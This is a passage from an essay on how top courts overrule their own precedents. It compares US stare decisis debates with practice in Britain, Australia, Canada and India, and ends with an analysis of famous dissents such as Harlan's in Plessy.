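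Sotomayor objected that this "gets stare decisis backwards". If Congress's reliance was improper only because *Humphrey's* was wrong, then reliance could never weigh against overruling it. Her logic is right, at least when one branch claims another's power. She also argued that companies and ordinary Americans had planned around agencies partly shielded from politics. Roberts answered with Gorsuch's passage about the reliance interests of the American people, from an opinion that Sotomayor had joined. He assumed that those interests lay in presidential control, although elected legislators and more than a dozen presidents had accepted some independence for agencies.

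Brandeis's reason for correcting constitutional errors does little to support *Slaughter*. *Humphrey's* allowed Congress to protect commissioners but did not require it to, so Congress could have ended the protection by statute. Now that the Court has held such protection unconstitutional for agencies like the FTC, Congress cannot restore it by statute. In *Dobbs*, by contrast, the Court could at least claim to be returning a question to legislatures.

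The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, differently. On the same day, it ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could keep her job for now, according to KPBS's *Here are the major Supreme Court decisions decided this term* (2026). The majority based the bank's independence on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States. In a concurrence that Sotomayor quoted, Kavanaugh warned that uncertainty about the bank's independence could destabilise the economy. His warning is very close to an argument from reliance, and it is hard to see why similar concerns deserved so little weight for other agencies.

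Critics thought the majority had barely applied stare decisis. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) calls the majority's treatment of precedent "grossly misleading". *A President Unbound*, published by the *California Law Review*, says the Court gave "little, if any, weight to stare decisis". Roberts did go through each of the four factors, but a judge who wanted to keep the precedent could have used them to reach the opposite result, as Sotomayor did.

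### Do the factors restrain anyone?

Sceptics say that judges first decide whether they dislike a precedent and then find that the factors support their view. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a judge who thinks *Roe* was egregiously wrong and deeply damaging can easily justify overruling it under the Court's standards or almost any other theory of stare decisis. The factors have no fixed weights, and even "workable" has more than one meaning, as *Plessy* shows.

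Changes in the Court's membership support the sceptics. Justice Thurgood Marshall complained in his *Payne* dissent that neither the law nor the facts had changed since 1987, only the justices. Membership also changed between the flag-salute cases, which Alito used as an example. He wrote that nothing had changed in the three years between them except the Court's recognition of its error, but two new justices had joined. Without their votes, only four justices would have supported overruling. The tests also have no effect unless the Court admits that it is overruling something, a problem that *Louisiana v. Callais*, a recent voting rights case, raises.

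Defenders can point to judges who voted against their own view of the law. Some of the justices behind the joint opinion in *Casey* apparently did so. Roberts dissented in 2016 when the Court struck down a Texas abortion law. Four years later he voted to strike down a nearly identical Louisiana law because the Texas decision was now precedent, although he still thought that decision was wrong. Such votes are better evidence of restraint than any list of factors, because the judges gave up results they believed were legally correct.

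These examples suggest that stare decisis can restrain judges who think a precedent mistaken but tolerable, but rarely those who think it egregious and have the votes to overrule it. That may be as much restraint as anyone should want. The post on The Volokh Conspiracy points out that a rule strict enough to save *Roe* from such judges would also have required them to preserve *Plessy* and *Korematsu*.

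Another defence of the factors is that they make judges give reasons that others can check. Roberts had to say why Congress's reliance did not count, and readers can now ask whether his answer would apply equally to a precedent he likes. Later judges and critics can challenge the stated reasons for a bad overruling, even though the factors don't prevent it.

Thomas instead concludes from the vagueness of the factors that judges should drop them and openly ask whether the precedent is demonstrably wrong. His rule is simpler, and it would have let Harlan vote to overrule *Plessy* the next time the question came up. But judges also disagree about what counts as a demonstrable error. The six justices from the *Plessy* majority who still sat in 1900 could have sincerely applied Thomas's rule and kept the precedent.

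## Top courts' freedom to depart from their own rulings

American arguments about when the Supreme Court should overrule itself assume that it may. Britain's highest court, which until 2009 was a committee of judges in the House of Lords, denied for most of the twentieth century that it had this power, then announced in 1966 that it did. That change is close to an experiment on whether a court corrects itself sooner once it is free to. The top courts of Australia, Canada and India have the same freedom under different conditions.

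### Britain's self-imposed rule

In *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898), the House of Lords held that its decision on a point of law was "conclusive upon this House afterwards". Only Parliament could then change a wrong ruling. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, accepted that this would sometimes cause injustice. He thought "occasional interference with what is perhaps abstract justice" mattered less than the "disastrous inconvenience" of letting people reargue every question, as quoted in *Precedents in the Court of Appeal* (2009). He suggested one exception, for decisions in which the judges had overlooked a statute or relied on a repealed one, because those decisions rested on a mistake of fact.

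The rule brought less certainty than Halsbury hoped. In the lecture *Departing from Precedent*, Reed (2023), the president of the UK Supreme Court, describes the "judicial gymnastics" the Law Lords used to distinguish precedents they did not want to follow. Lawyers knew the judges would never overrule an old decision, but could not be sure they would apply it.

On July 26, 1966, before the day's judgments, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Gardiner, read out an announcement known as the Practice Statement. Under it, the Law Lords would treat their former decisions as "normally binding" but depart from one "when it appears right to do so" (Gardiner, 1966). They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and "the especial need for certainty as to the criminal law". The announcement did not give lower courts the same freedom. It could not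 have freed the House from the 1898 decision if that decision had bound the House for ever, but Gardiner described the old rule as a "practice", which judges can change.

The House of Lords used its new power sparingly. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, a lecture by one of the court's justices, counts 14 cases between 1966 and 2009 in which the House openly relied on the 1966 Practice Statement to overrule itself. The legal scholar Alan Paterson puts the number of open uses at almost 25. The first seems to have been a 1972 case about a six-year-old boy who had wandered through a broken fence onto an electric railway line. The judges overruled a 1929 decision that occupiers of land owed trespassers no duty of care. The Supreme Court, which replaced the House in 2009, had openly used the Statement only three times by March 2024. Both courts also overruled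 some decisions without mentioning the Statement, and Burrows thinks this practice should end because it hides what the judges are doing.

One reason for the caution is that the court's twelve justices usually sit in panels of five. Reed repeats an old warning that if one majority could replace a tenable view with another, a third panel could bring the first view back, and no question would ever be settled. Suppose seven of the twelve justices favour one reading of a statute and five favour the other. If chance picked the panel, the five would have a majority on it with probability

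[C(5,3) × C(7,2) + C(5,4) × C(7,1) + C(5,5)] / C(12,5) = 246 / 792 ≈ 0.31.

When a party asks the court to overrule a precedent, at least seven justices sit. The same minority would still prevail on 196 of the 792 possible seven-justice panels, or about 25%. A larger panel therefore helps only a little, and stability depends mostly on the justices' reluctance to overrule a decision that is merely debatable.

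Burrows reduces the court's criteria to how clearly wrong the decision was, judged with hindsight, and how much disruption overruling it would cause. British judges, like the American Supreme Court, have tended to be slower to revisit their readings of statutes than their other rulings. Burrows doubts that they should be, arguing that Parliament rarely finds time for technical reforms and can legislate again if it dislikes the corrected reading.

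### Shivpuri and a mistake that lasted a year

The fastest British correction concerned attempts to commit crimes that turn out to be impossible. In *Anderton v. Ryan* (1985), a woman had bought a cheap video recorder she believed was stolen. The House of Lords had to assume that it was not stolen, and held that she had not attempted to handle stolen goods. A year later, the House of Lords heard the appeal of a man who had agreed, for £1,000, to receive and distribute a suitcase of drugs. He thought he was carrying heroin or cannabis, but the powder was snuff or something equally harmless.

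In the House of Lords' *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), Lord Bridge, who had been in the majority in *Ryan*, admitted that he could find no principle to distinguish the two cases. In *Ryan* he had called the purchase "objectively innocent". He now saw that every failed attempt is innocent in that sense, since a man who puts his hand into an empty pocket takes nothing. The intention makes it a crime. If *Ryan* had remained binding, Shivpuri would have gone free.

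Bridge knew that the Practice Statement called for special certainty in criminal law, and that overruling *Ryan* would uphold the conviction of a man who could otherwise have won. He answered that nobody could have relied on *Ryan*, because a person who believes he is smuggling heroin cannot also be counting on a ruling that would help him only if the heroin turned out to be snuff. He called the Statement an "effective abandonment of our pretention to infallibility", and wrote that the sooner the House corrected a serious error, the better. He also acknowledged help from a fierce article by the criminal law scholar Glanville Williams.

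This mistake was unusually easy to correct because the same question came back to the court within a year, almost nothing had come to depend on the first ruling, and one of the judges responsible for it was willing to admit he had been wrong.

### Jogee and the convictions left behind

A mistake about accomplices to murder lasted much longer. Suppose two men break into a house. The first knows that the second has a knife, and the second stabs the owner to death. In *Chan Wing-Siu v. The Queen* (1984) the Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories and Commonwealth countries, held that the first man would be guilty of murder if he had foreseen that the second might kill with intent to do at least serious harm. The House of Lords adopted this rule in 1997. The second man would be guilty of murder only if he intended to kill or seriously injure someone, so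 prosecutors had to prove less about the accomplice's state of mind than about the killer's.

In *R v Jogee* (2016), five justices of the UK Supreme Court decided that the law had wrongly equated an accomplice's foresight with an intention to help. Foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer that intention. An accomplice who did not intend to help is normally guilty of manslaughter, which can still carry a life sentence. The court traced the mistake to "an incomplete, and in some respects erroneous, reading of the previous case law". *Chan Wing-Siu* cited only two English cases. Later judges cited more but missed a Court of Appeal decision that contradicted the rule.

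The justices abandoned the old rule despite the need for certainty in criminal law, pointing out that the rule was still controversial, caused trial judges difficulty and had led to large numbers of appeals. They did not leave the change to Parliament, because judges had made the rule and could put it right. Australia's High Court, which was also free to overrule its own decisions, did not agree that the rule was a mistake. It had supported a similar rule and chose to keep it in *Miller v. The Queen*, decided six months after *Jogee*.

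The correction did little for people already in prison. *Jogee 30 months after Supreme Court* (ObiterJ, 2018) reports that almost 500 people are thought to have been convicted of murder as secondary parties between 2005 and 2013. Many would presumably have been guilty under the right test too. The justices wrote, in a passage quoted by ObiterJ, that putting the law right did not invalidate convictions reached by "faithfully applying the law" as it then stood. Anyone who had missed the 28-day limit for appealing needed special permission and had to show that they had suffered a "substantial injustice". The Justice Gap, a magazine about law, reported that the Court of Appeal soon held that a long sentence under the discredited rule was not enough by itself. The court also put the burden on the prisoner and called the test a "high threshold", according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *What is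 ‘substantial injustice’ for the purposes of a criminal case review* (2018). The Justice Gap's *John Crilly* describes the case of the first person understood to have succeeded, whose murder conviction was overturned in 2018.

The argument for the test is that it keeps the number of appeals manageable (Hewitt, 2023, *How Joint Enterprise Liability Neutered the Criminal Cases Review Commission in England*). Retrying old murders is also hard when witnesses have died or forgotten what happened. But a court worried about the number of appeals is more likely to refuse them when its mistake has affected more people. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has suggested that the test "may have become an obstacle to the correction of miscarriages of justice", according to The Justice Gap. Most of the convictions survived after *Jogee* overturned the precedent behind them,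 whereas Fred Korematsu's conviction was cancelled while the precedent in his case remained.

### Cheshire West and correction in the state's favour

Freedom to overrule does not always help the person the state has confined. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered adults who lacked the mental capacity to decide where to live. It held that such a person is deprived of liberty if she is under continuous supervision and control and is not free to leave. Her carers therefore needed legal authority to keep her there, and she was entitled to have a court review it.

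Seven justices of the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled that decision twelve years later, in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026). They held that the earlier majority had misread the European Court of Human Rights, which weighs many factors instead of applying a single test. They also held that someone without legal capacity can sometimes consent to her living arrangements by showing that she understands them and is happy with them. Walker (2026), in *Rule of law*, reports that disability charities were alarmed because fewer people will now receive the safeguards.

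Only the justices could correct this ruling, as one of their own reasons shows. A person who loses a human rights case in Britain can complain to the European court, but a public authority cannot. As 39 Essex Chambers explains, this meant that nobody could challenge a British ruling in that court for giving people more protection than the court required. Korematsu's lawyers faced a similar obstacle in the 1980s, when they could not appeal for a better precedent because they had won.

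### Australia and the return of a detention question

Australia's High Court has never regarded itself as strictly bound by its own decisions, but a party needs its permission to argue that one of them was wrong. In *John v. Federal Commissioner of Taxation* (1989), the judges listed four considerations that favour reopening a decision: it did not rest on a principle worked out carefully over a series of cases, the judges in the majority gave different reasons, the decision had caused inconvenience without any useful result, and people had not acted on it in a way that counted against changing it.

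The best-known test of this approach began with Ahmed Al-Kateb, a stateless Palestinian born in Kuwait, who reached Australia by boat without a visa in 2000. Officials refused to let him stay. He asked to leave, but no country would take him. In *Al-Kateb v. Godwin* (2004) the High Court held by four votes to three that the Migration Act required the government to detain him until it could remove him, even if that might never be possible, and that the Constitution allowed this.

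In *NZYQ v. Minister for Immigration* (2023), all seven judges rejected the constitutional part of that ruling. The case concerned a stateless Rohingya man who had served a prison sentence for a sexual offence against a child and had then been in immigration detention since 2018. The judges reasoned that detention cannot serve the purpose of removal when there is no real prospect of removing the person in the foreseeable future. Such detention is therefore punishment, which only a court may impose under the Australian Constitution. The government released about 150 people in the following weeks.

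The judges refused to reopen *Al-Kateb*'s reading of the statute because Parliament had since amended the Act on the assumption that the reading was right. This was a sensible way to handle reliance. Parliament kept the interpretation it had built on, and the detainees were still released because the Constitution now limited what the statute could authorise.

### Canada and its trial judges

In Britain, Australia and the United States, someone challenging a precedent of the highest court normally has to lose in the lower courts and then persuade the highest court to hear the case. The UK Supreme Court agrees to hear only about a quarter of the cases it is asked to take. The Supreme Court of Canada, by contrast, lets trial judges reconsider its precedents under certain conditions.

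In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Bedford* (2013), three women who had worked in prostitution challenged three criminal laws that they said made the work more dangerous. The Supreme Court had upheld two of them in 1990. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that a trial judge may revisit such a ruling if significant developments in the law raise new legal issues, or if a change in circumstances or evidence "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate". The trial judge in *Bedford* could consider whether the laws endangered the women's security, because the relevant principles had developed since 1990, but she was bound by the Court's earlier decision that one of the laws was a justified limit on free expression. The Court then struck down all three laws.

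*Carter v. Canada* (2015) concerned a ban on assisted suicide that the Supreme Court of Canada had upheld by five votes to four in 1993. A trial judge in British Columbia heard evidence from places that had since allowed doctors to help patients die, and ruled against the ban. An appeal court reversed her ruling because it thought the 1993 decision bound her. The Supreme Court unanimously restored her conclusion, writing that stare decisis is not "a straitjacket that condemns the law to stasis".

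Trial judges are well placed to hear evidence that a precedent rests on outdated facts, and under this rule the top court receives a full record instead of a lawyer's assertion. The Kansas judges who first heard *Brown* were not free to depart from *Plessy*. The danger is that every trial judge who dislikes a precedent will find new evidence. In *R. v. Comeau* (2018), a trial judge had relied on a historian's testimony to depart from a 1921 ruling on trade between provinces. The Supreme Court of Canada said that a new opinion about old history was not the kind of change that allows a trial judge to depart from precedent.

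### Liversidge v. Anderson

Two detention rulings, one from Britain and one from India, resemble *Korematsu* more closely because the judges in each accepted the government's word during an emergency. In 1940 the British Home Secretary, Sir John Anderson, detained Robert Liversidge without trial. A wartime regulation allowed this if the Home Secretary had "reasonable cause to believe" that a person had hostile associations. Liversidge sued for false imprisonment and asked for Anderson's reasons.

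In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941) the House of Lords ruled against Liversidge by four votes to one, with Lord Atkin dissenting. The majority held that the minister only had to believe honestly that he had reasonable cause, and did not have to show a court that the cause existed. In one way this was more deferential than the Supreme Court's ruling in *Korematsu*, since the regulation seemed to call for a judge to check whether the minister had reasonable cause. But the regulation at least required the minister to consider people one by one, whereas General DeWitt removed everyone of Japanese ancestry.

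The regulation ended with the war, but the Law Lords had no power to overrule the decision until 1966. They could limit it to its wartime setting, and in 1963 Lord Reid called it "a very peculiar decision". They did not openly admit the error until the *Rossminster* case, decided in December 1979 and reported in 1980. Tax officers had searched premises and seized documents under a law that again required "reasonable cause to believe". Lord Diplock wrote that the wartime majority had been "expediently and, at that time, perhaps, excusably, wrong".

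The tax officers still won. The case established that judges may examine whether an official really has reasonable cause, but it did not involve a detained person. Burrows does not include *Rossminster* among the 14 open uses of the Practice Statement. Lawyers nevertheless treat *Liversidge* as no longer good law. Like *Korematsu*, it lost its authority in a case that concerned something else and that the government won.

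### ADM Jabalpur

In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in India and detained many of its opponents without trial. A presidential order suspended the right to go to court to enforce several constitutional rights, including the protection of life and personal liberty. Several of India's regional High Courts held that judges could still review whether a detention complied with the statute that authorised it.

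India's Supreme Court reversed the High Courts in *ADM Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), by four votes to one, with Justice H.R. Khanna dissenting. It held that while the presidential order was in force, nobody could use habeas corpus to challenge a detention, even on the ground that it broke the government's own rules. The government's lawyer conceded that on this view a court could do nothing if an officer unlawfully killed someone. Detainees could not demand even a weak justification like the one the US Supreme Court had accepted in *Korematsu*.

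Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and in 1978 Parliament approved a constitutional amendment that bars emergency orders from suspending enforcement of the right to life and personal liberty. The amendment solved the practical problem within about two years, but it also left the Court few occasions to reconsider its ruling. The decision stood until *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017), in which opponents of a national biometric identity scheme claimed a constitutional right to privacy.

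The 2017 privacy ruling mattered to *Jabalpur* because the majority there had treated the Constitution's text as the only source of the right to liberty, and the text does not mention privacy. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine judges, called all four majority opinions of 1976, including one by his father, "seriously flawed" and declared the case overruled. Justice Sanjay Kaul agreed, which made a majority. Overruling *Jabalpur* was more closely connected to the result in 2017 than rejecting *Korematsu* was to the result in *Trump v. Hawaii*, though neither case involved emergency detention.

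### Does freedom speed correction?

The table measures from the first ruling to the decision that overruled or openly disowned it.

| Ruling | Correction | Years | The court's rule about its own decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to trespassers (Britain, 1929) | 1972 | 43 | Bound until 1966, then free |
| *Liversidge* (Britain, 1941) | *Rossminster*, 1979 | 38 | Bound until 1966, then free |
| *Chan Wing-Siu* (Privy Council, 1984) | *Jogee*, 2016 | 32 | Free |
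| *Anderton v. Ryan* (Britain, 1985) | *Shivpuri*, 1986 | 1 | Free |
| *Cheshire West* (Britain, 2014) | 2026 | 12 | Free |
| *Al-Kateb* (Australia, 2004) | *NZYQ*, 2023 | 19 | Free, but a party needs permission to reopen |
| Prostitution laws (Canada, 1990) | *Bedford*, 2013 | 23 | Free |
| Assisted suicide (Canada, 1993) | *Carter*, 2015 | 22 | Free; trial judges may reopen on conditions |
| *ADM Jabalpur* (India, 1976) | *Puttaswamy*, 2017 | 41 | Free, but needs a larger panel |
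| *Plessy* (United States, 1896) | *Brown*, 1954 | 58 | Free |
| *Korematsu* (United States, 1944) | *Trump v. Hawaii*, 2018 | 74 | Free |

The US Supreme Court was always free to overrule its own decisions, yet its corrections of *Plessy* and *Korematsu* were the two slowest. *Plessy* took 60 years to correct if the count runs to the bus ruling of 1956, and *Korematsu* is still uncorrected if a dictum does not count. In Britain, the rule binding the House of Lords to its own decisions did cause delay. It prevented the Lords from correcting the trespasser ruling for 37 of the 43 years it stood, and *Liversidge* for 25 of its 38. But *Liversidge* stood for another 13 years after the judges freed themselves from the rule, because they still needed a case in which to overrule it.

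Courts took 38, 41 and 74 years to disown the three emergency detention rulings. In each country the government had stopped using the powers long before then, so few people had a reason to sue. But *Al-Kateb* shows that new cases alone are not enough. People remained in indefinite detention throughout, and lawyers asked the High Court to reconsider the ruling in 2012 and 2013, but it decided those cases on other grounds. The court corrected the ruling only after all seven judges who decided *Al-Kateb* had left.

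These eleven rulings are too few, and too carefully chosen, to support an average. Most are famous, and all are included because a court eventually corrected them. The table leaves out mistakes that no court has corrected, so *Al-Kateb* would have been missing in October 2023. The countries also differ in more than their rules of precedent, including how easily a legislature can step in. The cases can still refute a general claim. *Plessy* and *Korematsu* show that a court free to depart from its own rulings may leave a grave mistake alone for generations, and *Shivpuri* shows that it may correct one within a year.

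Comparing Britain before and after 1966 gives better evidence, because the same court operated under both rules. For 68 years the House of Lords could not openly overrule itself. In the 43 years after the change, it did so at least 14 times. The comparison still exaggerates the difference, because the earlier judges had avoided some precedents they disliked by distinguishing them on weak grounds.

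## Dissents that later prevailed

Later courts agreed with the dissenting judges in *Plessy*, *Korematsu*, *Liversidge* and *ADM Jabalpur*. A dissent has no legal force when it is issued. Charles Evans Hughes, before he became US chief justice, described it as an appeal "to the intelligence of a future day". Justice Khanna quoted the passage at the end of his *Jabalpur* dissent, and L'Heureux-Dubé (2000), then a judge of Canada's Supreme Court, opened an article about dissents with it.

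A dissent can help that future court in three ways. It shows that judges disagreed at the time, it preserves the losing argument in a form lawyers can use, and it lets judges who change the law say they are returning to a predecessor's view. The dissents in these four cases all showed disagreement, but they varied much more in how well they served the other two purposes.

### What the dissenters argued

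Harlan thought the Louisiana act violated both amendments that Plessy had relied on. He argued that railways were public highways and that a law separating citizens by race on a public highway imposed a badge of servitude, which the Thirteenth Amendment forbids. He wrote that the Constitution does not "permit any public authority to know the race" of people exercising their civil rights (quoted in Hutchison, 2015, *The Harlan Renaissance*).

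Harlan also refused to ask whether the act was reasonable, the question on which the majority had let local custom decide the case. He thought a court should decide only whether the legislature had the power to pass the act. He dismissed the state school rulings briefly, noting that the most important of them, *Roberts v. City of Boston*, came before the amendments. This objection was already in the *Plessy* dissent when Chief Justice Taft cited *Roberts* in 1927. But Harlan did not say whether separate schools were lawful.

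The three dissents in *Korematsu* agree on little beyond the result. Justice Owen Roberts objected that the majority had split a single programme into pieces. He thought the army had designed its conflicting orders to trap Korematsu into entering an assembly center, which he called "a euphemism for a prison". He said he might have accepted a truly temporary exclusion, like clearing people from the path of a fire, so his dissent would be little help to someone whom a later government ordered only to leave temporarily.

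Justice Murphy granted that commanders need wide discretion, but he would have let them override constitutional rights only if the danger was too immediate for ordinary procedures. He disputed the army's claim of urgency, noting that nearly four months passed between Pearl Harbor and the first exclusion order, and almost eleven before the army removed the last person. The authorities had held individual hearings for people of German and Italian ancestry, and British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian aliens in six months. Murphy also quoted an official of a California vegetable growers' association, who admitted his group wanted Japanese American farmers gone for selfish reasons.

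Justice Robert Jackson thought this kind of inquiry was hopeless. The Court had only General DeWitt's unsworn report to go on, and commanders often act on information they cannot reveal, so judges would always have to take the army's word. He would not have interfered with the army, but he would not have convicted anyone for disobeying it either. He argued that a military order usually ends with the emergency, but a court that approves the order turns it into a constitutional principle, which then "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. As evidence, he cited how the majority had just stretched *Hirabayashi*, a ruling he had joined.

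Jackson's solution would have protected people who resisted the order and faced prosecution, but it offered nothing to the far larger number who obeyed and went to the camps. His warning about precedent is stronger, although it depends on later officials relying on the precedent, and for decades none of them tried to exclude another group.

A later court cannot follow both Murphy and Jackson, because Murphy wanted judges to test the government's claims and Jackson called such review "wholly delusive". Evidence that emerged in the 1980s gives both some support. It showed that Murphy was right to find the claim of urgency weak, but also that a judge who asked for proof in 1944 would have received a report the War Department had altered. When Chief Justice John Roberts condemned *Korematsu* in 2018, he quoted Jackson but did not adopt Murphy's test. Jackson was easier to quote in a ruling that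 deferred to a president, because he had never asked courts to check the evidence. CBS News reports that Jackson's dissent was Justice Antonin Scalia's favourite opinion.

Lord Atkin's dissent in *Liversidge* was narrower than any of these. He accepted that the law could have given the minister unconditional power to detain people. But the regulation required "reasonable cause to believe", which lawyers had always taken to mean a cause that a court could examine. He wrote that "if A has a broken ankle" does not mean "if A thinks that he has a broken ankle". He compared the majority's reading to Humpty Dumpty's claim that words mean whatever he chooses, and complained of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". Lord Maugham, who had presided over the case, wrote to *The Times* to object.

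Because Atkin was only interpreting a phrase, a later court could adopt his reading whenever the phrase appeared in another law. That happened in *Rossminster*, a case about tax searches, where Lord Diplock said that Atkin had been right.

Khanna had no such wording to rely on. He argued that people's liberty did not come only from the constitutional article that the presidential order had made unenforceable. Officials had needed legal authority to detain anyone even before India had a constitution, and suspending one article did not free them from the statute they claimed to be applying. In 2017, opponents of India's biometric identity scheme needed much the same argument for a right to privacy, and Justice Chandrachud wrote that Khanna had been right. Because of his dissent, the government passed over Khanna in January 1977 and made a less senior judge chief justice, and Khanna resigned.

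### Harlan's path to fame

Later judges adopted the reasoning in Atkin's and Khanna's dissents when they corrected the mistaken precedents. Harlan's dissent is more famous than either, but the Supreme Court did not use it in the same way.

According to Hutchison, Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* had almost no influence for half a century and appeared mainly in casebook footnotes. Lawyers took an interest only when the NAACP and other civil rights groups began to attack *Plessy* directly. Krishnakumar (2000) notes in *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent* that Warren did not mention the dissent in *Brown*. She dates the Court's first citation of it to 1961, in *Garner v. Louisiana*, a case about lunch-counter sit-ins, and says justices began quoting it often only in the late 1980s.

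Warren had reasons to leave Harlan's dissent out of *Brown*. Quoting it would have suggested that the Court had been wrong since 1896, which Warren avoided saying. Harlan's argument would also have covered every racial classification of citizens' civil rights, while Warren wanted to rule only on public education. The dissent may have helped lawyers prepare their attack on *Plessy*, but the Court corrected the precedent first and only later described the correction as a return to Harlan.

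Krishnakumar found that only ten later cases had cited or quoted Harlan's dissent by August 1999, so Hutchison probably goes too far in writing that it features prominently in every Supreme Court case about race since the civil rights era. Both writers say that justices mostly admired Harlan's wisdom in the 1960s, and that by the late 1980s some were quoting him against programmes that gave preferences to members of minority groups.

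Both sides claimed Harlan in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that "Justice Harlan knew better", referring to his dissent in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883, where he had defended Congress's power to protect Black citizens from discrimination. Chief Justice Roberts replied, "Indeed he did", but quoted Harlan's *Plessy* dissent instead, including the words "Our Constitution is color-blind".

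Hutchison describes a similar split among scholars. Conservatives read that sentence as a ban on any official use of race, while many writers on the left think Harlan's stand against segregation would have committed him to removing other racial inequalities too. Each side can find support in the text, because the preceding sentence is "There is no caste here". When lawyers disagree about how far a majority opinion reaches, they can ask what the court needed to say to decide the case. A dissent has no holding to limit its general phrases, so readers can apply Harlan's words to racial preferences he never had to consider.

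### What people leave out of Harlan's dissent

The "color-blind" paragraph begins with a much less quoted claim. Harlan wrote that the white race was dominant "in prestige, in achievements, in education, in wealth and in power", and that he did not doubt it would remain so "for all time" if it held to the principles of constitutional liberty. He then turned to the law, with the word "But". Hutchison concludes that Harlan wanted to preserve white dominance and was telling his colleagues that they did not need segregation laws to do it.

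Teaching American History's *Can the Constitution Be Colorblind?* defends Harlan by arguing that he was separating a sociological fact from a political imperative. Harlan's paragraph does make that separation, and Hutchison relies on it too. The two sources disagree about Harlan's attitude to the fact. His reference to the white race's "great heritage" suggests that he approved of it, but he might also have been trying to persuade white readers by reassuring them that equal rights would take nothing from them. The evidence better supports Hutchison's claim that Harlan asked for equality before the law and did not object to other kinds of inequality.

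Elsewhere in the dissent, Harlan described the Chinese as "a race so different from our own" that the country did not let them become citizens. He complained that a Chinese passenger could ride in the white coach while Black citizens, some of whom had perhaps risked their lives for the Union, could not. The comparison helped his argument by appealing to readers' contempt for the Chinese. In 1898 he joined a dissent in *United States v. Wong Kim Ark* that would have denied citizenship to a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents. A year later he wrote the opinion in *Cumming* that let Georgia close a Black high school.

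*Cumming* is harder to reconcile with Harlan's famous principle than the passage about white dominance is, because a public school board was spending tax money unequally on the two races. The parents had challenged that spending, though not segregation itself. This doesn't weaken Harlan's argument against the Louisiana act, but it does mean that judges who present their rulings as a return to Harlan are relying on a few selected sentences.

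### Which dissents become famous

Krishnakumar tried to explain why some dissents join the canon, the legal texts that lawyers treat as specially authoritative. She counted a dissent as canonical if the Supreme Court had referred to it favourably at least ten times. On her account, no dissent reached that status before the late 1930s, when the justices abandoned their resistance to economic regulation and had to admit that many earlier rulings were wrong. They then began citing the dissenters as a warning against repeating those mistakes. Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* and the dissents in *Korematsu* fit this pattern. Later justices used some other dissents to build new rights. These included dissents on free speech and wiretapping, which the justices cited before the Court had overruled the original decisions.

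Her explanation of the timing is persuasive for Harlan, but her threshold of ten citations is a little arbitrary. She counted seven citations of Murphy's *Korematsu* dissent and four of Jackson's, so the two met the threshold only because she combined them. At least two of the seven came from Murphy himself. She excluded self-citations for one of Justice Black's dissents, and under the same rule the *Korematsu* pair would have fallen short.

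She was partly answering Primus's *Canon, Anti-Canon, and Judicial Dissent* (1998). As she summarises him, Primus thinks the most important factor is whether later courts agree with the dissent's substance. She objects that courts have agreed with many dissents that almost nobody remembers. Her objection shows only that agreement is not enough by itself, and agreement could still be the most important factor.

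Some dissents are forgotten even after their view prevails. Two justices dissented in *Dred Scott*, but a civil war and a constitutional amendment corrected that ruling, so later courts had little need to cite them. Justice Stone dissented alone in the first flag-salute case, but the majority opinion that overruled it three years later is so well known that people quote that instead. A dissent therefore has a better chance of becoming famous if the correction comes slowly and from the Court itself. Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy* is famous partly because the Court took 58 years to reach *Brown*, and partly because Chief Justice Warren wrote a cautious opinion in that case.

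Lawyers also have reason to cite such dissents because they now have to show that their own arguments would not justify *Plessy* or *Korematsu*. Greene writes in *The Anticanon* that every legitimate constitutional decision must be prepared to refute the propositions these cases stand for, and a dissent already contains a refutation.

Most dissents never shape the law. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner studied all the Supreme Court's opinions from the terms beginning in 1963, 1980 and 1990, and a sample of 1,025 published decisions by federal appeals courts. At least one justice dissented in 62% of the Supreme Court cases, but later courts rarely cited dissents from either group. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since no justice cited Harlan's *Plessy* dissent while the NAACP was preparing its cases against segregation. But if most dissents had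 shaped the law, later judges would presumably have cited them more often.

Famous dissents are therefore a misleading sample. Suppose judges write 1,000 dissents, later courts adopt the views in 30 of them, and five of those become famous. All five will look prophetic, because people call a dissent canonical only after later courts have agreed with it. Someone who knows only those five might conclude that dissenters usually have better judgment than their colleagues, even though later courts accepted just 3% of the dissents. Harlan's record shows the effect. People remember his lone dissent in *Plessy*, but few of them also recall that he dissented in *Wong Kim Ark*.

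Epstein and colleagues' account of "dissent aversion" also helps explain why some mistaken rulings have no dissent. Writing a dissent takes effort and annoys the judges in the majority, who have to revise their opinion to answer it, so a judge who disagrees may keep quiet. A unanimous ruling is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. *Hirabayashi* is a good example if Irons is right that five justices had serious doubts.

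Epstein and colleagues point out that a dissent can also do harm if it exaggerates what the majority decided. In dissent, Justice Owen Roberts described *Korematsu* as the case of a citizen punished for refusing imprisonment in a concentration camp "solely because of his ancestry". His account of the programme may well have been more honest than Justice Black's. But when the Court condemned *Korematsu* in 2018, it condemned something close to Roberts's version of the case, and so said less about the exclusion order that Black had upheld.

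### Rulings without reasons

In April 2025, in *Trump v. J.G.G.*, the Supreme Court lifted a judge's orders that had stopped the government from deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote a separate dissent criticising the majority for intervening without full briefing or oral argument. When the Court made mistakes in the past, she wrote, "it left a record so posterity could see how it went wrong", citing *Korematsu* as an example.

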